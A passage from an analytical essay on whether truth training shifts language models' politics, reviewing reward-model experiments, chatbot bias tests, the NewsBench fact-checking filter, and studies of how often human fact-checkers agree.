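Other studies in Wojcik and colleagues' review had mixed results. In one, a large enough panel of informed lay people did better than three expert journalists. In another, even well-informed raters with help from algorithms did worse than professional fact-checkers. Several studies found conservative or highly polarised raters less accurate on average, although people on both sides tend to agree about which news sources are reliable. Partisanship can also be useful. Mohammadi and colleagues describe research in which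 volunteers with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others, with no notable loss of quality.

Wojcik and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, also tested whether notes chosen by their algorithm changed readers' minds. In a survey, people who saw such a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The notes persuaded people in both parties, which a fact-check from a distrusted source might not do. The survey doesn't show whether the notes were right, because a persuasive note that was wrong would have produced the same result.

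A developer can average the judgments of a balanced panel or require both sides to agree. Averaging gives a label for nearly every claim, including some that one side rejects, as in the example of the 60% majority. Requiring agreement gives far fewer labels but protects better against a mistake that only one side makes. Wojcik and colleagues required agreement because they thought displaying a bad note would do more harm than missing a good one.

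The stricter approach can also work for training, as long as the developer treats a lack of agreement as a missing label and looks for other evidence, such as court rulings or official counts. If the developer taught the model that every claim without cross-party support is contested, either party could make the model treat an inconvenient fact as an open question just by rejecting it.

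## Does training for truth change a model's politics?

Training a model on truth labels might shift its politics even if both parties agreed on every label. A model that learns to prefer true statements about films and planets could start to prefer one party's slogans as a side effect. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this. Researchers still cite it as proof that truth training pushes models to the left, which overstates what the experiment showed.

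### The 2024 experiment

Santurkar and colleagues had found that models lean somewhat to the right after pretraining and move left once developers fine-tune them. But fine-tuning data usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so nobody could say which one caused the shift. Fulay and colleagues isolated truthfulness by training reward models on it alone.

The researchers used four collections of true and false statements. FEVER contains facts from Wikipedia about people and things, such as that Usain Bolt is a sprinter. SciQ contains science questions. TruthfulQA contains questions that can lead models to repeat popular errors, such as what happens if you say "Bloody Mary" three times in front of a mirror. The last collection has 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. The researchers paired true statements with false ones and trained each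 model to score the true one higher.

The three base models came from the Pythia family, whose pretraining data is public. They had 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers trained each size on each of the four collections, which made 12 combinations, and ran each combination five times on different splits of the data.

The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score, and the gap was usually larger in the larger models. All 12 combinations used the same pretraining data and the same political statements, so a quirk in either could have pushed every result the same way. The results therefore can't be treated as independent coin tosses, which would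 come out this lopsided towards the left only about 0.3% of the time.

The researchers also tested three ordinary reward models, which other developers had trained on people's preferences between answers. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores too.

The political lean varied by topic. The table combines the overall effect of a statement's political side with the adjustment for each topic, both from the researchers' regression. A negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher.

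| Topic | Truth-trained reward models | Ordinary reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 | −0.60 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The truth-trained models favoured the right on taxation and the death penalty, and on the minimum wage they hardly favoured anyone.

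The main effect of political side was −0.050 for the truth-trained models and −0.516 for the ordinary ones. Reward scores have no fixed unit, so this tenfold difference doesn't mean that ordinary preference training produces ten times as much bias. One model's scores might range from −1 to 1 and another's from −10 to 10, depending on their data and how long they trained. A fair comparison would first divide each gap by the spread of that model's own scores. In regressions like this one, the main effect also often describes a single baseline topic, so neither number is necessarily an average over all topics.

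### Checks for political content and style

Political content in the training data might have explained the lean, so the researchers searched the data for political keywords and read the matches. About 2% of TruthfulQA had some political content, and less than 1% of the other collections did. SciQ, for example, had 35 items about climate change. GPT-3.5 also read 1,000 examples from each collection and found very little. The researchers removed the political items they had found and then trained the models, but the lean still appeared.

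The models might also have learned to score statements by their style. Many of the false statements in FEVER are negative, such as one that the director Blake Edwards "refused to direct anything". If right-leaning political statements also contain more words like "no" and "not", a reward model could give them lower scores because of those words, regardless of their content. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that used only single words and phrases of two or three words. On the generated facts, its political lean was similar to that of the full models, so style may explain the result there. On the other three collections, its lean had no clear relationship to theirs.

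The phrase test can miss differences in tone. In one published pair, the left-leaning statement is a cheerful prediction that investing in clean energy "will create jobs and lead to a more sustainable future", while the right-leaning one is a complaint that clean-energy subsidies "distort the market and waste taxpayer money". A large model could respond to that difference in tone even if no single phrase revealed a statement's political leaning.

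### Were the political statements a fair test?

The clean-energy pair has a more serious problem, because both statements make factual claims. If the evidence supports one claim better than the other, a reward model that scores it higher is doing what its developers trained it to do. Other pairs are purely about values, such as whether women should have a right to abortion. Some mix values and facts, such as the pair that sets a statement that universal basic income is *necessary* against a statement that it discourages work. The average gap over all these pairs doesn't show whether the model has a political preference or is judging the facts correctly.

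GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and a model with a political lean may write more convincingly for one side. For example, the right-leaning statement about public transport is that people "should rely on private vehicles", which many conservatives would find odd. When Fulay and colleagues asked another model to classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement inappropriate for its side, but the team still warns that generated data can introduce bias.

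The facts may explain part of the lean, but they don't explain the pattern across topics well. Some people think the lean reflects the facts, and *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) calls it inevitable in its title. If truth training favoured the left because the left's claims are more often true, the gap should be widest where the science most clearly supports the left, which is probably on climate change. But the truth-trained models' gap was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, and much of the disagreement about unions concerns values.

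A defender of this explanation could reply that training on trivia might teach a model to rely on a sense of what is true that it already had from pretraining, even though it doesn't teach the model facts about unions. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) examines how stable that sense is. It trains classifiers to recognise truth in a model's internal activity, using only uncontroversial statements, then applies them to 360 controversial statements while the model plays a liberal or a conservative. The paper hypothesises that the claim of massive fraud in the 2020 election will register as true when the model plays a conservative and as untrue when it plays a liberal. If so, a reward model that relies on this sense of truth could pick up the politics of whatever character the model plays by default.

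### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

The truth-trained models may have acquired their political lean in pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found more politically aligned material in pretraining collections than in the data developers use for later training, by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.7. Most of the political material in English training data leans left, according to research summarised in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026). A base model could learn from such text that left-leaning positions tend to appear in the same kind of prose as textbook science. Training it to prefer textbook science would then raise the scores of both the science and the left-leaning positions.

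Fulay and colleagues did not establish the source of the lean. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, have since shown that reward models inherit values from their base models. They compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave every word in its vocabulary. Models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma words about love and relationships.

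Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both bases, with the same data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons, and reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many. The generated collection in the 2024 experiment had only about 2,000 pairs, so values from pretraining could easily have survived. But love and freedom don't correspond to left and right, so these results show how a political lean could persist without showing that one did.

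Different training recipes can give the same base model different biases in its truth judgements. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked models whether social-media posts were true and varied the poster's job. They compared two models built from the same Llama base, one trained with an openly published recipe called Tülu 3 and the other trained by Meta. Both recipes made the model better at telling true claims from false ones, but the Tülu 3 model also became slightly more likely to doubt a post from someone in a lower-status job, such as a line cook. The Meta model did not. The effect was less than one percentage point, and none of seven commercial models showed it.

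Their study also shows how to separate a real effect from noise. Any training slightly changes how a model reacts, even to irrelevant details. The researchers therefore gave each poster a favourite colour, a star sign, a favourite season and a pet, and measured how much training changed the model's response to those details. They counted the effect of a job only if it clearly exceeded this drift. Fulay and colleagues had no comparable measure of how much training unrelated to truth shifts a reward model's political scores.

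### Partisan structure inside a model

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for politics in a model's internal activity. She fed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each author's party from the numbers inside the model. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe could tell which was which about 94% of the time. When asked directly, the model named the right party for only 64% of tweets. Its internal activity therefore held much more partisan information than its answers did.

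Tam then pushed the model's internal activity along the direction the probe had found while the model completed sentences. Given "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" and pushed left, the model cited an Economic Policy Institute study on higher earnings for about 41 million workers. Pushed right, it cited a Cato Institute study that put the cost at about $1,200 a year for the average family. On other prompts, it invented quotations from real politicians. Pushing the model along this direction therefore changed the facts it presented or made up, as well as its tone.

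Does training after pretraining cause such a shift? A companion paper, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), compared the same model with its base version on 84 unfinished sentences. The base model often took a side, but not always the same one. It wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The finished model described both sides. The range of its internal partisan scores was less than a quarter of the base model's, but the partisan direction was still there. When Tam strengthened internal features linked to partisan policy talk, the base model's text became partisan, while the finished model's stayed balanced.

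Tam suggests that the left lean in many earlier studies may come from their format, because a model that has to agree or disagree with a statement can't give both sides. This can't be the whole explanation, because models could answer freely in the survey by Stray and colleagues, and most still pleased liberals more than conservatives. Tam's result also comes from a single small model.

In Tam's study, the finished model's average internal score was on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. Most of that offset was a constant left over from the tweets she had used to analyse the model. The single feature that contributed most responded to formal writing with numbered points and cited statistics, a style more common among Republicans in that set of tweets. A score can therefore look partisan when it mostly measures format, and the same could be true of the reward scores from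 2024.

### Can developers train the slant away?

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 experiment as showing that truthfulness training itself causes a left-leaning bias, and argues that developers need to correct models afterwards. Its method targets unequal treatment. The researchers found, for example, that GPT-5.5 would write a strong critique of Christianity but not an equivalent one of Islam, offering instead to criticise particular doctrines and movements.

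The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, with two kinds of reward. The first is for direct, substantive help with political requests from either side. The second is highest when an answer falls halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic. They multiplied the second reward by a helpfulness score so that the model couldn't earn it by saying nothing.

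Training on only about 1,000 prompts raised the model's average consistency score from 36.3% to 78.3%. The best commercial model tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 67.5%. Training also raised the model's score from 82% to 98% on a separate Anthropic test of whether a model helps equally with opposing requests. One AI model graded the answers during training and a different one graded the final test, so it is less likely that the trained model had only learned to score well with one particular grader.

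It is unknown whether the training made the model less accurate. Phan and colleagues report that the model stayed helpful, but their main results include no test of factual accuracy, and a helpful answer can be wrong. The halfway reward is a particular risk to accuracy. If a wage rise eliminates no jobs in the left-leaning example and three million in the right-leaning one, the model gets a higher reward for an answer in between, whatever the evidence supports. The researchers say that their method affects only contested framing and leaves consensus positions unchanged. A developer could check this by asking the model the same factual questions about politics before and after the training.

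In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to limit the damage from slanted data by labelling it. They trained a small Llama model on political articles that all favoured one side, each labelled with its slant. When they then asked the model for unbiased writing, it treated opposing requests even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. Random labels gave no benefit (49.4%), so the improvement depended on the labels matching the articles. The original model scored 82.0% before training on the slanted articles, so the labels prevented only part of the harm.

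Their experiment doesn't settle the question of accuracy either. A related method raised accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8% on a task with no political content: judging whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Three of the nine training runs didn't improve much.

### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", did so in 50%. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Schorr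 (2026) covered the findings under the headline *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

The *Post*'s method exaggerated the lean. It told the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. In a replication, removing that limit cut GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers to 62%, and removing all of the *Post*'s instructions about style and length cut it to 34%. Some questions also had a "right-leaning" answer that few conservatives would give, such as that the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Among questions on which at least 30% of each party took the side assigned to it, the share fell to 16% for GPT-5.5 and to zero for Claude Opus 4.8.

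A milder lean remained in the same replication. AI graders judged about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's answers to these questions, and 16% of Claude's, to be at least somewhat left of centre, though few of GPT-5.5's were far from the centre. This is broadly consistent with the survey by Stray and colleagues.

The *Post*'s scoring also mixes facts with values, as the 2024 experiment did. The Decoder points out that on some of the topics, right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. The scoring counts it as bias when a chatbot states the consensus on such a topic.

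The test can't show what causes the lean, because the chatbots had already gone through every stage of training. But two of GPT-5.5's answers count against blaming truth training. It supported higher taxes on the wealthy and argued against the death penalty, the two topics in the table above on which the truth-trained reward models favoured the right. If truth training has the same effects in current models as it had in Pythia, GPT-5.5's positions on these topics must come from something else, such as labellers' preferences or a company's own choices. Grok may reflect such a choice on trans rights, where it gave only right-leaning arguments, which matched Elon Musk's public position.

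### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could answer the question by improving on the 2024 experiment. They would start with current base models from several developers, because a result from one model family may reflect only that family's pretraining data. From each base model, they would train one reward model on true and false statements, and a control on an equal number of pairs unrelated to truth or politics, such as correctly and incorrectly spelled sentences.

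The control is essential because a reward model's scoring layer is new, so the model has no meaningful political scores from before training to compare with. Suppose the truth-trained models favour left-leaning statements by 0.20 standard deviations of their own scores and the controls favour them by 0.15. Truth training would then account for only 0.05, and the rest would come from pretraining or from the political statements. A further control could use the same true and false statements with the labels shuffled, which would keep the topics and wording of the truth data but remove the link between the labels and the truth.

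People from each party, not a language model, should write the political statements, and the researchers should test facts and values separately. In the factual test, they would pair true statements from one side with true statements from the other, and false statements with equally false ones. For example, they could pair the true statement that the federal minimum wage has not risen since 2009, which supporters of an increase like to cite, with an accurate report of the Congressional Budget Office's 2019 estimate of job losses, which opponents like to cite. The values test would cover questions such as whether higher pay for millions is worth some lost jobs.

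| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Truth-trained models and controls lean equally | The lean comes from pretraining or from the wording of the statements |
| Truth-trained models lean further than controls on the 2024 pairs, but not on matched facts or values | The 2024 pairs differed in truth or in style |
| Truth-trained models lean further on matched facts | Truth training makes them favour one side's facts beyond what the evidence justifies |
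| Truth-trained models lean further on values | Truth training changes their politics, not just their view of the facts |

The researchers should write down these predictions before they see any results, as AlDahoul and Zaki did when they confirmed their findings on 400 new claims. They should also use each reward model to train a chatbot, then test the chatbot's accuracy and its answers to open political questions. A small political lean in reward scores might disappear during training or grow as the chatbot learns to produce whatever scores highest.

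## How fact-checking filters work and how far checkers agree

Training a model on true and false political statements requires someone to label them. A fact-checking filter automates much of that work, and *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail. NewsBench tests how well AI models answer questions about news and politics. Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, built it with help from journalists, policy experts and intelligence analysts. NewsBench only scores answers, but a developer could use the same steps to block answers, correct them or train a model.

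### One answer, step by step

Suppose a chatbot writes: "The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 since 2009. Most studies find that raising it costs jobs. A $15 minimum would devastate small restaurants, so Congress should not raise the minimum wage."

The filter first splits the answer into single claims. In NewsBench, an AI model lists every statement that might be checkable. The filter keeps those that make sense on their own, are specific enough to check, make only one assertion and preserve the answer's meaning. It drops "Congress should leave it alone" because that is a value judgement. "Devastate small restaurants" is harder to classify, because a filter could discard it as too vague or rewrite it as a checkable claim about closures. If the filter discarded opponents' vague warnings but rewrote supporters' vague promises as checkable claims, only the promises could be rated "false".

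Human fact-checkers also have to choose which claims to check, and they rarely agree. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) reports that 880 sentences from US presidential debates included only one that all nine sources considered worth checking. A filter that checks every claim avoids some of this disagreement, but only for claims that are preserved when the text is split into separate claims.

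Next, the filter searches for evidence, and its verdict can depend on which studies it finds. Neumark and Shirley's review, in which about 79% of the preferred estimates showed employment falling, supports the sentence about "most studies". If the search returned only the study by Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, which found little change in low-paid jobs, the evidence would count against the sentence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 language models predicted the ratings that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims. The models did poorly on their own and better with curated evidence, so whoever curates the evidence has a lot of influence over the verdict.

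The filter then applies a threshold to reach a verdict. A lenient checker might accept "most studies find that raising it costs jobs" because 79% is a large majority. A strict one might count only statistically significant estimates, or object that the sentence ignores the size of the rise. The filter also needs a rule for claims that remain unclear.

Finally, the developer has to decide what to do with the verdict. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 1% of true claims. Blocking every answer that contains a rejected claim would lose about 16% of accurate answers with 17 claims, while deleting only the rejected claims would lose 1% of the true claims. Publishing a correction leaves the answer intact. Li and Bakker, in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a similar approach on X with language models that write Community Notes. The developer could also train the model on the verdicts, but the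 model would then learn the filter's mistakes.

### How often experts agree that a claim is false

To test their standards, Wilde and colleagues had specialists independently label about 300 claims from AI answers, and senior experts settled the disagreements. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The specialists reached 0.39 on whether a claim was false and 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on Forum AI's method, sets 0.67 as the minimum acceptable level.

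Suppose two checkers each mark 20 of the same 100 claims false. If they chose at random, they would disagree on about 32 claims. An alpha of 0.39 means they disagree 61% as often as they would by chance, or on about 20 claims. They agree on the other 80, but 70 of those are claims that both accept. Of the 30 claims that at least one calls false, they agree on only 10. A filter that copied the first checker would reject 10 claims that the second accepts and accept 10 that the second rejects.

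The difference in raw agreement may also be smaller than the gap between 0.39 and 0.72. If half the answers in a neutrality test were neutral, raters would disagree on 50 of every 100 answers by chance, and an alpha of 0.72 would mean they disagreed on 14. The two scores could therefore correspond to 80% and 86% agreement. Alpha is lower for factual claims partly because few of them are false, which makes it easy to agree by chance.

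Detailed rules probably also helped the specialists agree about neutrality. They followed a flowchart that first sorts the user's request by type. For example, if a user asks for an argument for one side, writing it counts as neutral and refusing does not. The 0.72 is evidence that different people can apply Forum AI's rules consistently, but it doesn't measure whether the rules are right. Wilde and colleagues concede that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere.

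The specialists recorded their reasoning too, and most of their disagreements about factual claims were about thresholds. For example, one AI answer said that "most states openly say" the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could agree on which governments had said so and still disagree about whether that was enough for "most states".

Politics can easily influence a checker's threshold, though disagreement over thresholds may seem less worrying than disagreement about the facts. A checker might accept "most studies find job losses" when 79% of estimates point that way, yet reject "most economists support a rise" when a similar majority does. She could do this without noticing, and an alpha that pools every checker and every claim can't show whether it happened.

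### What happens to unclear claims

NewsBench checkers may mark a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicts it, so unclear claims and claims on which there is legitimate disagreement count as true. For example, "a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment" and "a $15 minimum wage would not reduce employment" would probably both count as true.

This rule keeps checkers from taking sides on contested claims. But it also means that a high score shows only that there are no clear falsehoods, and some claims may still lack evidence. The rule would be risky as a training reward, because a model could get a full score for stating a contested claim as settled fact. Evans and colleagues wanted to penalise this kind of overconfidence.

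The opposite rule, which treats a claim as false until someone proves it, would teach a model to avoid contested topics and would penalise whichever side had attracted less research. A third option is a separate label for unclear claims, which would let a developer reward the model for expressing doubt. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to preserve ambiguity in their labels. For now, a senior expert chooses a single label when specialists disagree, and if a larger group still can't agree on a hard case, the majority decides.

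Experts can't check every claim in thousands of answers, so Forum AI built an AI judge to imitate them. The judge rejects too many claims. Its published averages imply that experts had accepted roughly half of the test claims it called false. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 such disagreements and found that in 60% the judge was right or the claim really was ambiguous. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Counting such cases, Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. But their own rule is to pass ambiguous claims, so some of the defensible verdicts are still mistakes.

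### Rating the sources

A filter can also rate an answer by the sources it cites. NewsBench sorts each source into one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It separately marks news organisations whose editorial independence a state has compromised. A formula then combines the source type and this mark into a score from 0 to 100.

Experts agreed well on the type of source (alpha 0.83) and somewhat less on state control (0.69). Sorting sources by type can treat political sides alike. For example, the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute and the libertarian Cato Institute, whose studies appeared on opposite sides in Tam's experiment, would both count as think tanks. State control is more open to dispute. The examples of state-controlled media include Russia's RT and Qatar's Al Jazeera, while the BBC and America's NPR count as independent. People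 who trust Al Jazeera or distrust NPR would classify those outlets differently.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to design their own source ratings without expert guidance. They compared the sources each system identified as bad with the experts' verdicts, using Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance. The expert-guided system scored 0.79, while the other two scored 0.30 and 0.03. These results show that two developers could each build a plausible rating system and exclude very different sources. The comparison doesn't test whether the experts were right, because it used their own definition of a bad source as the standard.

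Other rating systems score whole outlets. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* used scores from NewsGuard, a service in which journalists rate news sites, and treated sites scoring below 60 as unreliable. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, warn that such ratings are too coarse to judge individual articles, because the same outlet can publish accurate and inaccurate work. Ordinary people who rate outlets tend to distrust those they don't know, which penalises new and specialist publishers even when their work is accurate.

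### How four models scored

Wilde and colleagues asked four models 3,135 questions in May 2026. About half the questions came from places where people discuss politics online, and experts or AI wrote the rest. The models could search the web. An answer passed the factual test if an AI judge found no false claim in it.

| Model | Passed factual test | Passed neutrality test | Average source score | Lean when not neutral |
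|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 74.8% | 74.3 | 15.5 to 1 left |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.8 | 4.9 to 1 left |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 82.2% | 81.5 | 12.7 to 1 left |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.1% | 70.1% | 73.7 | 4.2 to 1 right |

The last column covers only answers that failed the neutrality test and had a clear political direction, so it doesn't show how often a model was slanted. For example, Claude's failures leaned left more consistently than Gemini's, but the two models failed about equally often.

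A fact-checking filter can miss many slanted answers. GPT-5.5 failed the neutrality test on 25.2% of its answers and the factual test on 8.9%. At least 16% of its answers were therefore slanted without containing anything that the judge considered false, even if every answer with a false claim was also slanted. Claude had the best source score but the second-worst factual score, so good sources didn't guarantee accuracy.

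The factual scores exaggerate some differences, because one false claim fails an entire answer and longer answers have more chances to fail. Claude's answers contained 17 checkable claims on average, and Gemini's contained 11. The factual judge marked 4.3% of Claude's claims and 3.1% of Gemini's as false, a much smaller difference than their pass rates suggest. GPT-5.5 still had the lowest rate, at 0.85%. But the judge was built partly on GPT-5.5, so it may make the same mistakes and fail to flag them. Its access to web evidence reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

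The results from these four models show that a model can do well on accuracy and less well on neutrality, but not whether training for accuracy makes models less neutral. Across all four, the correlation between the two pass rates is close to zero, at about 0.05. Without Grok it is −0.81, which would suggest a strong trade-off. With only four models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.95 in either direction before researchers could confidently rule out chance. The models also differ in their pretraining data, labellers and company policies, any of which could affect both scores.

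### The argument over human fact-checking

Political scientists were arguing about fact-checking before anyone automated it. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticised fact-checkers for rating a statement that contains several facts as if it contained only one, and for rating predictions, which nobody can yet know to be true or false. In their view, both practices assume that facts are unambiguous, so there can be no real political debate about them. A politician who contradicts the fact-checker then appears to be lying, even if the evidence allows more than one interpretation. They called this assumption a "naïve political epistemology", where epistemology means a view of how people come to know facts.

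NewsBench avoids the first problem by splitting answers into single claims, and its rule on unclear claims partly addresses the third. Predictions remain a difficulty. None of its four criteria for keeping a claim explicitly excludes predictions or claims about causes, so whether these are kept depends largely on whether the AI model classifies them as checkable.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics had overgeneralised and had given no numbers to support some of their anecdotes. Her own study found that fact-checkers were highly consistent. According to the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns*, when at least two of three leading American fact-checkers examined the same claim in a campaign advertisement during the 2008 and 2012 elections, they reached similar conclusions 95% to 100% of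 the time. Amazeen argued that fact-checking has an important role as long as politicians deceive people in unambiguous ways.

Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because fact-checkers who shared a political bias might agree just as easily. He also accused Amazeen of ignoring the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about the future or causes.

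Even so, agreement is worth measuring, because frequent disagreement would show that some labels are wrong. Uscinski's distinction between kinds of claim also helps explain why later studies seem to contradict each other.

### Clear claims and borderline claims

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but less well on statements in between. Only about one in ten statements had been rated by both. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported an overall kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.52.

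*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in statements that Donald Trump made as president. PolitiFact and the *Post* almost always agreed about whether a statement contained something false. The *Post* nearly always gave a harsh rating to statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", its harshest rating, but the *Post*'s ratings of statements that PolitiFact rated "half true" looked almost random. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.45. The near-perfect agreement about falsehood is less impressive than it sounds, because the *Post*'s database included only statements it had already judged false or misleading.

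In the largest comparison, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking” fact checkers*, matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking organisation, had examined. The ratings were identical for 521 of them, or 69.6%. The researchers then read the other 228 and sorted the reasons:

- 98 came from differences between the rating scales.
- 59 came from a different focus.
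- 57 involved claims that were not quite the same.
- 13 came from timing, because Snopes had rated a claim "unproven" and PolitiFact had rated it false.
- Only one was a direct contradiction.

Lee and colleagues conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact agree closely, but the two can rate the same claim differently when they focus on different parts of it. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "false", because their salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact rated it "mostly false", because their office budgets had grown. A developer who uses such ratings as rewards has to decide whether that difference matters.

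In all these comparisons, the fact-checkers had chosen the claims themselves, and they tend to choose suspicious ones. PolitiFact rated a claim true or mostly true in only 11% of its articles, and Snopes did so in 29%. A filter has to handle whatever a model writes, so studies in which someone else chose the material are more relevant. Allen and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to research their 207 news articles, which Facebook's software had selected, many because they seemed likely to be false or misleading. The three checkers gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles and three different ratings to 8.7%. Their kappa, 0.38, was close to the alpha of 0.39 in NewsBench.

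| Material | Who chose it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign advertisements, 2008 and 2012 | Fact-checkers | Similar conclusions on 95% to 100% of claims |
| 749 claims examined by Snopes and PolitiFact | Fact-checkers | Same rating for 69.6% |
| 207 news articles | Facebook's software | All three checkers agreed on 49.3% |
| About 300 claims from AI answers | Researchers | Alpha of 0.39 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because they use different measures. For example, three people agree less often than two, and a scale with more ratings leaves more room to differ. Still, agreement is lower where the checkers didn't pick the claims. Wack and Warren describe research in which a third set of hired checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time on 188 posts from X.

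Borderline verdicts are also hard to audit, because the people who give them can't always explain them. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), several fact-checkers struggled to say how they had reached a verdict, and some referred to gut feeling or "instinct". One Polish fact-checker said his organisation decides verdicts as a group to reduce the risk of bias. Some organisations, including Britain's Full Fact, publish a sentence or more instead of a one-word rating. This tells readers more, but a developer who wants a truth label has to derive it from the text.

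### What would show that labels follow the labellers' politics?

Allen and colleagues found that their three professional fact-checkers agreed less about political articles (an average correlation of 0.56) than about other articles (0.69). The checkers' own politics may have influenced their judgement, but political articles may also contain more vague or disputed claims. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know the checkers' politics and give the same claims to people from both parties.

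Suppose left-leaning checkers reject 30% of the claims that help the right and 10% of those that help the left, while right-leaning checkers do the reverse. The labels would depend on who assigned them. If both groups rejected 30% of the right's claims and 10% of the left's, the difference would have to come from the claims themselves or from something the groups shared, such as their sources. Researchers should examine borderline claims separately, because mixing them with easy ones would obscure most of the effect. Forum AI says its panels include people with different perspectives, so it could check whether specialists with similar politics agree more often than specialists with different politics.

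Invented evidence would test thresholds even more cleanly. Researchers could show one checker a fictional survey in which 60% of economists support a minimum-wage rise and ask whether "most economists support a rise" is true. They could show another checker with similar politics the same survey with support and opposition reversed, and ask whether "most economists oppose a rise" is true. The evidence is equally strong in both versions, so if left-leaning checkers accept the first claim more often than the second, and right-leaning checkers do the opposite, their politics are affecting the threshold.

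Neither test would detect a bias that checkers in both parties share. To detect one, researchers need claims that later evidence settles independently of the checkers, such as a claim about a vote count that an official recount confirms or refutes. Comparing their ratings with the recounts would show whether the checkers had wrongly rejected one side's claims more often than the other's, even if every checker had agreed at the time.

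## When one political side is corrected more often

Correcting one political side more often is weak evidence of discrimination by itself, since an unbiased checker will do the same if that side says more false things. American free-speech law doesn't treat it as proof of discrimination either.

### The same totals from different causes

Sides A and B each post 1,000 claims. A filter catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, whoever posted them. If 10% of A's claims and 20% of B's are false, the filter flags 125 of A's claims and 200 of B's.

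If instead 10% of claims are false on each side, but the filter wrongly flags 13.3% of B's true claims, it again flags 125 of A's claims and 200 of B's.

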